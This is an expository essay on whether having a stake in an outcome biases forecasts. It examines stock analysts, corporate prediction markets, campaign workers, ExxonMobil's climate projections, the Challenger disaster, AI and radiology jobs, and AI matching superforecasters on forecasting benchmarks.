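Stock analysts at investment banks advise the public on which shares to buy. In the 1990s, these banks earned much larger fees from the companies that issued the shares, which gave the analysts a reason to rate those shares favorably.

Michaely and Womack, in a 1999 paper on analysts' conflicts of interest, studied 391 companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 and 1991. They compared "buy" recommendations from the bank that had managed the sale with those from unconnected firms. Over the two years from the first day of trading, companies recommended by their own bank returned over 50 percentage points less than companies recommended by outsiders. Part of this gap opened before the analysts made their recommendations, because the outsiders tended to pick shares that were already rising. But the banks' picks also did worse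 after the recommendations.

The analysts may have sincerely overrated their clients. A bank is more likely to win a company's business if its staff think highly of the company, so even an honest analyst at that bank would tend to be too positive. *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2014) tests this explanation by comparing analysts' stock recommendations, which small investors follow, with the same analysts' forecasts of the company's next earnings, which professional investors watch closely. An analyst who sincerely overrates a company should be too positive in both. Many analysts with a conflict of interest instead gave glowing recommendations alongside restrained earnings forecasts, which suggests that the flattery was deliberate.

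A sincere optimist could also issue cautious earnings forecasts and glowing recommendations. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people restrain their wishful thinking when a forecast will soon be checked. A company reports its earnings within months, whereas "buy" has no precise meaning and no deadline. Low forecasts can also be a favour to company managers, who like them because they are easier to beat.

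In 2002, New York's attorney general published emails in which analysts at the bank Merrill Lynch privately disparaged internet companies whose shares they were recommending to the public. The following year, ten investment banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle similar complaints. These cases show that some analysts misled investors deliberately, but they don't establish how common this was, because the investigators were looking for the worst examples.

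### Betting at Google, Ford and Koch

Some companies let their employees bet on the company's future in an internal prediction market. Employees trade securities that pay 1 unit if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 0.70 implies a 70% chance. The companies hope the bets will reveal bad news that employees would not tell their bosses directly.

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) analysed markets at three companies. Google's ran from 2005 to 2007, with 1,465 traders and 70,706 trades. Ford had 902 traders, and Koch Industries, a basic-materials conglomerate, had 57 hand-picked traders. Cowgill helped set up Google's markets while working there.

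Many of Google's markets were about its quarterly goals, such as launching a product by a deadline or reaching a certain number of users. Employees priced the good outcomes too high. The table shows by how much, after adjusting for the markets' other pricing errors.

| Subject of Google market | Number of markets | Average overpricing of the best outcome for Google |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing projects on time | 38 | 24 points |
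| Quality of products | 22 | 9 points (not statistically significant) |
| Demand for products | 51 | 4 points (not statistically significant) |
| News from outside the company | 42 | −11 points |

Google employees were too pessimistic about outside news, so they did not overrate everything that was good for the company. They were most optimistic about deadlines, over which they had the most control. Control can justify optimism, but the outcomes already reflected the employees' efforts and still fell short of the forecasts implied by market prices.

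Strategic misreporting would explain why the bias was strongest for deadlines. Google displayed the prices on its internal home page, and a team that was behind schedule might have wanted its project to look healthy. Misreporting would also have cost traders little, because the prizes for good forecasting were only $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter, worth far less than a good reputation with one's manager.

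Other evidence suggests that employees sincerely believed their overly optimistic forecasts. When Google's share price rose by 2%, the prices of good outcomes in its internal markets rose by 3 to 4 points relative to an ordinary day, and the effect soon faded. Employees have no obvious reason to try harder to impress their managers on such days, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute the change to mood. Recently hired employees were more optimistic than others. Most had come straight from university and may have mistaken goals for forecasts, although Google advised setting targets that teams would hit about 65% of the time. The bias disappeared by the end of the sample, which fits learning better than a lasting incentive to flatter.

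Members of the project team and their friends made about 10% of the trades. The friends were significantly more optimistic than other traders. The team members were slightly more optimistic, but their difference could be due to chance. Software engineers and staff at the main office tended to bet the other way, which pushed prices back towards realistic levels. Cowgill and Zitzewitz conclude that flattery, overconfidence, mood and inexperience all contributed to the optimism.

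Koch's markets mostly covered events outside the company, such as commodity prices and elections, and had no general bias towards good outcomes. At Ford, employees predicted which new car features would appeal to focus groups, and prices were on average about 11 points too high. But traders there could express optimism only by buying, so the researchers couldn't separate optimism from a general preference for buying over selling. The abstract of the published *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) mentions the optimistic bias only at Google.

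The markets were biased but still forecast more accurately than the companies' experts. At Ford, the average squared error of the market's sales forecasts was about 25% lower than the official forecaster's, though with only 78 forecasts the difference could be due to chance. At Google, the market's error was 27% lower than that of the managers who set the ranges employees bet on. As in the coin example, inside knowledge more than made up for the bias.

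### Campaign workers

Political campaigns are a useful case because the outcome can be measured precisely and arrives on a known date. In *Campaign Perceptions of Electoral Closeness*, Enos and Hersh (2015) surveyed almost 4,000 workers on nearly 200 Democratic campaigns during the 2012 US elections, from President Obama's down to state legislative races. They asked each worker what share of the vote they expected their candidate to win.

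Enos's *campaigns are not good at estimating whether they will win*, in Good Authority, reports results for 127 of the less prominent races. Most campaigns expected a larger share of the vote than they got. Among the campaigns of non-incumbents, 93% overestimated their share, and most predicted a win in races they lost. No campaign predicted a loss and then won. A national swing against the Democrats can't explain the overestimates, because Obama was re-elected and Democrats gained seats in both houses of Congress.

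Campaigns have good reason to exaggerate their chances in public, since donors and volunteers desert a hopeless candidate. But the survey was anonymous, so workers had little to gain by inflating their answers. This suggests that they believed their forecasts, although some may have doubted the promise of anonymity because their own party had helped to organise the survey.

Whether the workers' stake caused the error is less clear. People volunteer for candidates they admire, and candidates who think they have no chance usually don't run, so optimists would be overrepresented in any year. Small campaigns also have little information, since few can afford good polls. Enos and Hersh found that campaigns for higher office and those of sitting politicians were more accurate. These campaigns usually have more information about their voters, although their workers have at least as much at stake.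 The study also had no comparison group of neutral forecasters with the same information about the same races.

People can remain too hopeful even when they have good information. According to Good Authority, Mitt Romney's own polls suggested that he would lose the 2012 presidential election, but some people in his campaign stayed hopeful because the rallies felt good. This resembles the biased search that Kunda described.

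### What ExxonMobil's scientists projected

An oil company has as much to lose from global warming as almost any organisation, because governments that take warming seriously may restrict the use of its products. If having a stake in the outcome always distorted forecasts, the company's own projections of warming should have been too low.

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (*Science*, 2023) assessed all the known warming projections that scientists at Exxon, and later ExxonMobil, recorded between 1977 and 2003. The scientists produced some of these themselves and took others from outside researchers. Depending on the method of comparison, between 63% and 83% of the projections were consistent with the warming that followed. The projections averaged 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, about the same as those of independent researchers at the time.

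Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect projection and 0% is no better than assuming the temperature would not change. The company's projections averaged 72%. The projections that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

The company's public statements were very different. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, dismissed climate projections as based on unproven models or speculation, and his successor, Rex Tillerson, was still disparaging the models in 2013. This looks like strategic misreporting, since the company had better information than it admitted. In 1977 a senior Exxon scientist had told the company's management committee that burning fossil fuels was the most likely way humans were changing the climate.

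But the projections show what the scientists believed, and the chief executives may not have believed the same thing. Raymond may have read the research and sincerely disbelieved it, like the oil executive in Rigoli's model. Determining whether the executives were sincere would require private messages from them, like those that exposed the Merrill Lynch analysts.

Several things may have kept the scientists accurate. They published some of their work in scientific journals, where their reputations depended on the judgment of other climate researchers. The physics was well enough understood to leave little room for wishful interpretation. The company also needed realistic projections for its planning, so an error would have been expensive. Finally, the scientists were forecasting global temperature, and they might have done worse at forecasting demand for oil.

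### Engineers and managers on the space shuttle

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on the 25th shuttle mission, killing its seven crew members. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the disaster, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle and crew. In an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that the estimates ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, and that working engineers gave the higher estimates and management the very low ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

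Feynman found a similar gap for the main engines. Engineers at one NASA centre put the chance of an engine failure at about 1 in 300, while their managers put it at 1 in 100,000.

Single events seldom show who judged a probability better, but these estimates were a thousand times apart, which is far enough for the shuttle's record to distinguish them. The shuttles flew 135 missions before NASA retired them in 2011, and two ended in the loss of the vehicle and crew, or about 1 in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. The risk was not really constant, because NASA redesigned parts of the shuttle after the Challenger disaster. But the redesign probably made the later flights safer than the early ones, so it does not make the managers' estimate more plausible.

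Feynman considered two explanations for the managers' figure and did not choose between them. The managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to persuade the government to keep funding it, or they may have sincerely believed the figure, which would mean they hardly communicated with their own engineers.

The engineers' jobs also depended on the shuttle programme, so that stake alone does not explain the difference. But managers also had to defend the budget and the launch schedule. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, recommended a delay because cold weather might stop the rubber seals from working. A senior executive there then told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company approved the launch. The head of engineering changed his decision once he thought about it as a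 manager, though he had no new information. NASA was also pressing the company to reconsider, so the change may reflect that pressure more than any change in what he believed about the seals.

### Selection, information and hierarchy

These cases give little support to Bénabou and Tirole's prediction that people are more biased when they have invested more in skills they can't use elsewhere. At Google, the newest employees were the most optimistic. This fits a different explanation, that companies attract people who think too well of them and experience gradually corrects the error. However, software engineers can easily change employers, so Google is not a strong test of the prediction.

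Knowledge reduced the error in some of these cases but not in others. Google's programmers bet against the general optimism, and real estate lawyers avoided the worst of the housing bubble, but mortgage bankers bought second homes despite knowing a great deal. Feedback may explain the difference. Google's employees saw their bets settled every quarter and could learn which deadlines slipped. The bankers watched prices rise for years, which seemed to confirm their beliefs until it was too late to change course.

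Hierarchy can make an organisation's forecast too optimistic even if each person in it judges well. If each layer of management softens a warning slightly before passing it on, the people at the top may believe a figure that nobody lower down would accept. An outsider who compared only the official forecast with the outcome would attribute the error to the managers' personal stake, when it came mainly from the softened warnings.

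Prediction markets can avoid this problem if senior managers tolerate the forecasts. Google failed for six quarters in a row to hire an executive for an important new project, as its internal market had forecast. One of Google's leaders joked to the staff that he was shocked by the lack of "brown-nosing" at the company, then changed the plans for the role, and Google filled it the next quarter. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four cases at other companies in which senior managers had internal markets closed or restricted after the markets forecast trouble with projects, one of which became a well-known fiasco. The managers may have wanted to avoid embarrassment, but they may also have already known about the trouble, or worried that employees would trade the company's shares on the news.

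## Forecasts that AI would replace radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or ten at most, and said that people should stop training new ones. By late 2026 AI could match radiologists on some kinds of scan, but the United States and Britain had more radiologists than in 2016. Most radiologists had expected their jobs to survive. Some of what protected those jobs had little to do with how good AI was at reading scans, so people may give radiologists too much credit when they say, as they often do, that radiologists forecast better than outsiders because they knew the work.

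This case differs from those of the mortgage bankers and campaign workers because two groups with opposite stakes forecast the same events. Hinton stood to gain if AI succeeded, and the radiologists stood to lose.

### Hinton's forecast and his stake

At a machine learning conference in Toronto, Hinton said it was "just completely obvious" that AI would do better than humans within five years, and that "people should stop training radiologists now" (Lohr, 2025, *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, New York Times). *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he put the upper limit at ten years. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down.

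Hinton had spent most of his career on neural networks, including decades when few other researchers took them seriously. By 2016 he was working part-time for Google, which had bought his start-up three years earlier. A prediction that neural networks would soon outperform specialist doctors reflected well on his life's work and suited his employer. His stake was in the technology's success, since he had nothing obvious to gain from radiologists losing their jobs, and it probably concerned his status and identity more than his income. Nobody has shown that this stake affected his forecast.

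The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that Hinton shared the stage with two other leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, and that nobody objected. Gans found the argument compelling at the time. Neural networks had recently become much better at recognising images, and someone who knew this but knew little about hospitals could have reached Hinton's conclusion without wanting it to be true.

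### What radiologists expected

*An international survey on AI in radiology in 1,041 radiologists* (Huisman, Ranschaert and colleagues, 2021) surveyed radiologists and trainees in 54 mostly European countries between April and July 2019. When asked whether AI was putting the diagnostic radiologist's job in danger, 62% of the 1,041 respondents said no, 25% said maybe and 13% said yes.

Of the 401 who answered "yes" or "maybe", 82% explained their answer by saying that AI would change the radiologist's role without replacing it. Another 10% expected full replacement, and 6% expected partial replacement that would reduce demand for radiologists. The last two groups together made up about 6% of the whole sample.

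In a second paper on the same survey, Huisman and colleagues report that 82% of respondents expected AI to change radiology within ten years. In the longer term, 47% expected it to replace radiologists partially, and 1% or 3% expected full replacement (the paper gives both figures). Respondents who rated their own knowledge of AI as advanced were more likely to expect partial replacement (odds ratio 4.04) but less likely to think the job was in danger (odds ratio 0.43). They seem to have thought that AI could take over some of the work without eliminating many jobs.

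Only 2.2% of the French radiological society's members, 2.6% of the Italian society's and 13.7% of the Dutch society's responded to the survey. Other respondents found it through social media or a newsletter about AI, so the sample probably included too many AI enthusiasts. The question about danger also included no date or request for a probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for the answers.

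Trainees in a later survey may have been more worried, though they answered a different question. In *Radiology Residents' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), 29.9% of 3,666 residents agreed that AI would reduce the demand for radiologists.

The profession's official bodies have forecast a shortage of radiologists, the opposite of what Hinton's advice implied. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, published in June 2026, estimates that the UK has 32% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs and that this shortfall will reach 40% by 2030 if trends continue. The Neiman Health Policy Institute, a research body linked to the American College of Radiology, projected in 2025 that the number of US radiologists would grow by 25.7% between 2023 and 2055 even without more training places, according to HealthDay's *Current Radiologist Shortage Projected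 to Persist to 2055*. It expected the shortage to persist because demand for scans would grow at a similar rate.

These bodies have a stake too. The Royal College openly uses its census to argue for more training posts, and also decides how many radiologists count as enough. Its forecast to 2030 extends recent trends in scans and staff, so it would overstate the shortage if AI began to save radiologists a lot of time. Some radiologists also doubted the American projections. Radiology Business' *Radiologists skeptical of projections that rad shortages will persist into 2055* quotes one who was "highly skeptical" of forecasting the workforce 30 years ahead.

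### Three forecasts in one

Hinton's remark combined a claim about technology with advice about careers. The advice makes sense only if AI reads some images as well as a radiologist, AI goes on to do most of the reading, and hospitals then employ fewer radiologists. Each of these forecasts could come true without the next. Gans makes a similar distinction and points out that Hinton was an expert on whether machines could interpret images, but not on what else determines whether a hospital needs radiologists.

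| Forecast | What radiologists expected in 2019 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI reads some images as well as a radiologist | About four in five expected AI to act as a second reader | Correct for some images, including screening mammograms |
| AI does most of the reading | 47% expected partial replacement and 1–3% full replacement | Wrong so far |
| Hospitals employ fewer radiologists | About 6% expected full replacement or lower demand | Wrong so far, as numbers have grown |

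### Reading some images as well as a radiologist

The best evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the full results of a trial there in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software decided whether one radiologist or two should read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers.

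Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, with the same rate of false alarms. The main measure was the number of cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, which the screening had presumably missed or which had grown since. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI was at most 20% worse, and it did. The radiologists in the AI group also did 44.2% fewer readings, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review.

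The Swedish trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, so it did not test AI alone. The same review describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial that came closer to testing Hinton's claim. AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, which was close enough to meet the trial's standard for being no worse.

The number of AI products is weaker evidence. By early 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology*. But many of these devices only sort or measure images. Charles Kahn, who edits a journal on AI in radiology, told Lohr that the tools "for the most part look for one thing". One program may check a chest scan for lung nodules and another for rib fractures, while a radiologist checks for anything that might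 be wrong.

The first forecast was therefore correct within ten years for some images, but Hinton's five-year version was too early. The Swedish trial only began enrolling women in April 2021.

### Doing most of the reading

Until recently, a radiologist had to look at almost every scan. In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara received European certification for software that can report a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist seeing it. The software does this only for mammograms it classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. About 97% of screening mammograms are normal, so such software could eventually do most of the reading in breast screening.

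That has not happened yet. Screening programmes follow national guidelines, some of which forbid such use, and Vara says that programmes will not adopt it in clinical practice immediately. The largest published study behind the certification did not test such use, because radiologists read every mammogram themselves. It covered 463,094 German women, and radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without. They chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed in other ways.

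Companies are also automating the reading of other kinds of scan. The Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine's *AI in Practice* describes software that removes normal chest scans from radiologists' worklists, though the description comes from the seller. Aidoc has an AI that drafts whole reports. In June 2026, the FDA gave it a status that speeds up review, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The AI was still investigational on 30 November, when Aidoc released a study of more than 20,000 cases, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026).

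In ordinary hospitals, AI has changed the workload little. The Royal College's census found that 75% of UK radiology departments use AI and 58% use it to help interpret images. Of those 58%, 13% said it had reduced their workload, 15% said it had increased it, and nearly three-quarters noticed no change. One radiologist complained of having to check the software's findings on stroke patients and often having to explain in the report that they were wrong. The census figures are the opinions of department heads, who would gain from extra staff, and some of the tools were new. Still, Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down, because someone has to work out which findings are false.

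### How many radiologists have jobs

The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, according to the American College of Radiology. Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* gives a smaller rise of about 12% between 2010 and 2022, only slightly faster than population growth. Training places increased by about a third between 2010 and 2025. Lohr found that the radiology staff at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system, had grown by 55% since Hinton's forecast, to more than 400.

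Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that American employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs in May 2026, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Gans quotes an earlier average of $520,000, which was 48% higher than in 2015, while consumer prices had risen by about a third.

The UK's National Health Service had the equivalent of 4,396 full-time consultant radiologists at the end of 2025, 4.3% more than a year before. Competition for training places in radiology has also grown, from four applicants per place in 2013 to eleven in 2025. However, 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze at some point in 2025, which the Royal College of Radiologists blames on tight budgets, so hospitals that are short of radiologists by the College's standards are not always hiring.

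Hinton's advice would have been bad for a medical student who took it in 2016. Radiology training takes five or six years, so a student who ignored him would have qualified in the early 2020s and found plenty of well-paid work. The advice is harder to judge for someone who starts training now, qualifies in about 2032 and hopes to work into the 2060s.

### Why the jobs survived

Radiologists in the UK spend 48% of their time reporting on images, according to the Royal College of Radiologists, and much of the rest in meetings about patients, advising other doctors and teaching. They also have more scans to read every year. The number of complex scans in the UK, such as CT and MRI, has grown by 5.9% a year since 2020, and by 9% in the latest year. American radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

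If AI cut the reading of every type of scan by 44%, as it did in the Swedish breast screening trial, UK radiologists would save about 21% of their working time. But if the number of scans kept growing by 5.9% a year, they would be doing as much reading as before within about ten years, and at 9% a year within about seven. A 44% cut is a high estimate for other scans, because much of the saving in Sweden came from dropping second readings, and radiologists read most other scans only once.

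AI can also add to the demand. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it has made scans cheaper and faster to produce, so doctors order more of them. The Royal College notes that using AI to help scanners take images can leave radiologists with more to report.

Payment rules and liability also protect radiologists. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. If software misses a tumour, it is unclear who is responsible. Gans adds that insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because one faulty program could harm many more patients than one careless doctor.

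*Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* argues that these protections make radiology a poor model for other work. Workers have reasonable job security if the law forbids customers to hire anyone else and a replacement would probably face lawsuits. An occupation without such protections could lose jobs to software no better than what radiologists already use.

### Hinton's reply

In 2025 Hinton told Lohr by email that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects that in a few years a radiologist and AI together will interpret most medical images, and that AI will make radiologists more efficient and accurate.

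Hinton's reply that he was speaking only about image analysis is a fair defense of his first forecast, since AI did learn to read some images as well as radiologists, though later than he first said. But it doesn't justify his advice to stop training radiologists, who spend about half their time on other work. The number of radiologists has also risen, while his advice implied it would fall.

The claim to have been wrong only about timing is also hard to disprove. The psychologist Philip Tetlock lists it among the usual defences of experts whose predictions have failed. It may be true, but a forecast can't be scored if it can always come true later. The new forecast is for "a few years", so it can at least be checked by about 2030.

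### Whether radiologists saw more clearly

*This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that in early 2026 technology executives at Davos and a White House paper both cited radiology in discussions of AI and jobs. The case could suggest that threatened professionals judge their prospects better than excited outsiders. Radiologists' answers in 2019 do look better than Hinton's forecast, and radiologists may have understood what would hinder the use of AI. When Huisman and colleagues asked them about this, the most common answer, given by 62%, was ethical and legal issues, which did turn out to matter.

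But 77% also expected AI to make their workflow more efficient, and six years later most British departments that used AI to interpret images had noticed no change in workload. A radiologist who thought AI would never be much good at reading mammograms would also have said in 2019 that the job was safe, and would have been right for the wrong reason. Someone who had never thought about AI but knew that few professions disappear in ten years would have given the same answer.

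Computers have advanced furthest in breast radiology. Yet in Huisman and colleagues' 2019 survey, the odds that a breast radiologist expected AI to partially replace radiologists were about half those for other radiologists (odds ratio 0.48). For example, if half of the others expected it, about a third of breast radiologists would have. This looks like the denial that theories of motivated reasoning predict among the people with the most to lose. But breast radiologists also had a good reason for doubt, because software for finding breast cancers had been on sale since the early 2000s and had a reputation for flagging too many harmless spots. The survey also compared many subspecialties, so a few differences could have arisen by chance.

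Another comparison within the survey, however, suggests that fear for one's own job did not strongly affect the answers. Interventional radiologists, who treat patients with procedures such as unblocking blood vessels, have less to fear from software that reads images. If fear had a strong effect, they should have judged the diagnostic radiologist's job differently from colleagues who do it, but Huisman and colleagues found no link between subspecialty and fear of replacement. The comparison is rough because respondents could list several subspecialties and many interventional radiologists also read scans.

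Differences in knowledge explain the gap between Hinton's forecast and the radiologists' at least as well as differences in stakes do. John Mongan, a radiologist and AI expert at the University of California, San Francisco, says in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* that the people making the predictions "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology". The experience of Gans and his co-authors, economists whose jobs did not depend on the outcome, supports this. After studying what radiologists do, they wrote in *Prediction Machines* that people would keep five roles in medical imaging, at least in the short and medium term, though they left open whether radiologists or other specialists would fill them.

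Radiologists may also have helped make their forecast come true. In 2019, 79% thought radiologists should take the lead in developing AI, and the Royal College now recommends that they lead its use in hospitals. A profession that helps decide which tools hospitals adopt, and who has to check them, has some control over whether those tools replace it. Its confidence may then be justified, but that confidence is weak evidence of how well radiologists would forecast an event they could not influence.

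### What one profession can show

Hinton and the radiologists each predicted roughly what suited them, as we would expect if their stakes biased their forecasts. The same pattern would appear if each had relied on what they knew best, or if doctors who expected AI to take over had avoided radiology. The answers of 1,041 people do little to separate these explanations, because they all concern the future of one profession, and the survey can't be repeated under different circumstances.

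The case also became famous because the forecast failed, and looking only at such cases makes insiders seem more accurate than they are. A fair test would choose occupations before anyone knew what would happen to them, as researchers can now do for other professions facing AI.

Radiology could provide a better test than it has so far, because jobs are easy to count. Researchers could ask breast radiologists, interventional radiologists and AI developers for the probability that the NHS will have fewer than 4,396 full-time equivalent consultant radiologists at the end of 2031. Every UK radiology department completes the Royal College's census, so the answer would not be in dispute. Asking the same question about each region would give more outcomes to score, though a national budget cut or a change in the rules on AI would affect every region at once.

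## Superforecasters, mathematicians and AI researchers forecasting their own replacement

Early in 2026, superforecasters expected AI to overtake them sooner than AI experts or the public did. AI systems roughly matched superforecasters by that summer, so all three groups' forecasts were probably too late, but the superforecasters, who had the most to lose, were the closest. Insiders in other fields did worse. Two of the world's best Go players expected to beat a program that then beat them, and in 2016 AI researchers thought that machines would take over surgery decades before they took over AI research. Mathematicians disagreed with one another, and in 2026 AI solved open problems much faster than most forecasters had expected.

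Hinton and the radiologists answered different questions, so their forecasts are hard to compare. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids this problem by asking several groups the same precisely worded questions at the same time.

### Three groups and one question

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, runs the panel and surveys it every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, who answer alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Many of the same people return, so researchers can see who changes their mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests this may help to tell real updating from noise.

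Most of the experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were not AI researchers. The 277 who answered in August and September 2025 included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at think tanks. The wave also included 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. An "expert" median (the middle answer) therefore mixes people who build AI with people who study its effects.

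In its fifth survey, which the institute published in February 2026, the panel forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test the institute also runs. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. These figures appear in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* by Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by professional superforecasters.

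Superforecasters gave the earliest date of any group, though they should have given the latest if they were playing down a threat to their income and status. Their early date could reflect bracing for that loss, or alarm. One could check this by comparing the same groups' answers to questions on which superforecasters have nothing particular to lose.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Public |
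|---|---|---|---|
| When will AI beat superforecasters on ForecastBench? | 2028 | 2030 | 2033 |
| When will AI complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success? | 2028 | 2030 | 2037 |
| What share of sales of newly approved US drugs will come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040? | 45% | 25% | 15% |

The software question comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a report on a survey in April and May 2026. Superforecasters gave a date two years earlier than the experts did, the same gap as on the question about their own replacement. Having a stake in that question therefore probably did little to move their date in either direction.

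Superforecasters were not always ahead, which weakens the comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that up to December 2025 the two groups usually agreed, and that when they differed, experts tended to expect more progress, though drug discovery was an exception. By the spring, superforecasters had revised their view of AI the most. The panel rates AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7 and agriculture at level 9. Over nine months the average superforecaster moved up by 0.39 levels, the average expert by 0.20 and the average member of the public by 0.07. The early date for ForecastBench fits this general shift, but superforecasters may also have known more than other people about their own benchmark.

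Individual forecasters sometimes expected much slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported in October 2025 that Nate Silver, known for forecasting elections, expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters. The economist Tyler Cowen, who does not forecast for a living, said one to two years. Cowen's estimate was much closer, but they are only two people, and Cowen has been generally optimistic about AI.

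### Roughly level by the summer of 2026

ForecastBench scores humans and AI systems on yes-or-no questions drawn from data series, such as share prices and interest rates, and from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The human benchmark is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters who answered one set of questions in 2024. AI systems now answer different questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute adjusts each Brier score for question difficulty. A bad forecast is penalized less if the question was hard, and a good forecast earns less credit if the question was easy.

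In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. According to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best system is the start-up Cassi AI's, which combines several models, searches for current information and has a further model write the final forecast. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance about 41% of the time. On the market questions alone, it was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters.

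The institute warns that its comparison becomes less reliable as the 2024 forecasts age, and that the results fit AI matching superforecasters better than AI surpassing them. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026, which would remove the need to compare forecasters across different years.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions, so it has no frozen benchmark. The table combines scores from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). A score of zero would mean that the teams did equally well.

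| Season | Bots' score against professionals, points per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is tiny compared with how much scores vary from question to question (p = 0.935), so chance could easily have produced it. Wilson adds that four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Most bots are much worse than the best ones. A team of all 274 bots scored 12 fewer points per question than the professionals.

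These results don't yet prove any of the panel's dates wrong, but they make 2030 and 2033 look late. The question was when AI would beat superforecasters, and no system has done so by a clear margin overall. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) already describes AI as equal to or better than top humans on traditional forecasting questions. An earlier essay, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), noted that people who extended the trend in the scores had long expected AI to overtake superforecasters in 2026 or 2027. On the evidence so far, that method did better than all three medians, and it doesn't require inside knowledge of forecasting.

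### Disagreeing about what the milestone means

Superforecasters predicted an early AI win on ForecastBench but argued that it would mean little. According to Good Judgment, they were among those who most clearly pointed out features of the benchmark that would make such a win easier. For example, new systems enter every two weeks, so one will eventually pass the human score by luck. Many questions are also about weather, sport or financial data, where a machine's speed at looking things up matters more than judgment.

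A personal stake might bias such interpretations more than it biases predicted dates, because a date can turn out wrong and superforecasters have built their reputations on scores. Whether a benchmark measures "genuine" forecasting is a question with no set resolution date, so someone who wants to believe that human forecasters will remain valuable has more freedom in answering it.

Good Judgment has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its objections should be judged on their merits. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* says that the 2024 superforecasters faced many questions under severe time limits, worked alone and could not update their forecasts as news arrived. About eight people on average answered each question, whereas the company normally uses at least 16, working in teams. Teams outperformed individuals in controlled experiments during an earlier tournament, so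 the 2024 benchmark probably understates what superforecasters can do. This objection is sound, and the institute accepts part of it.

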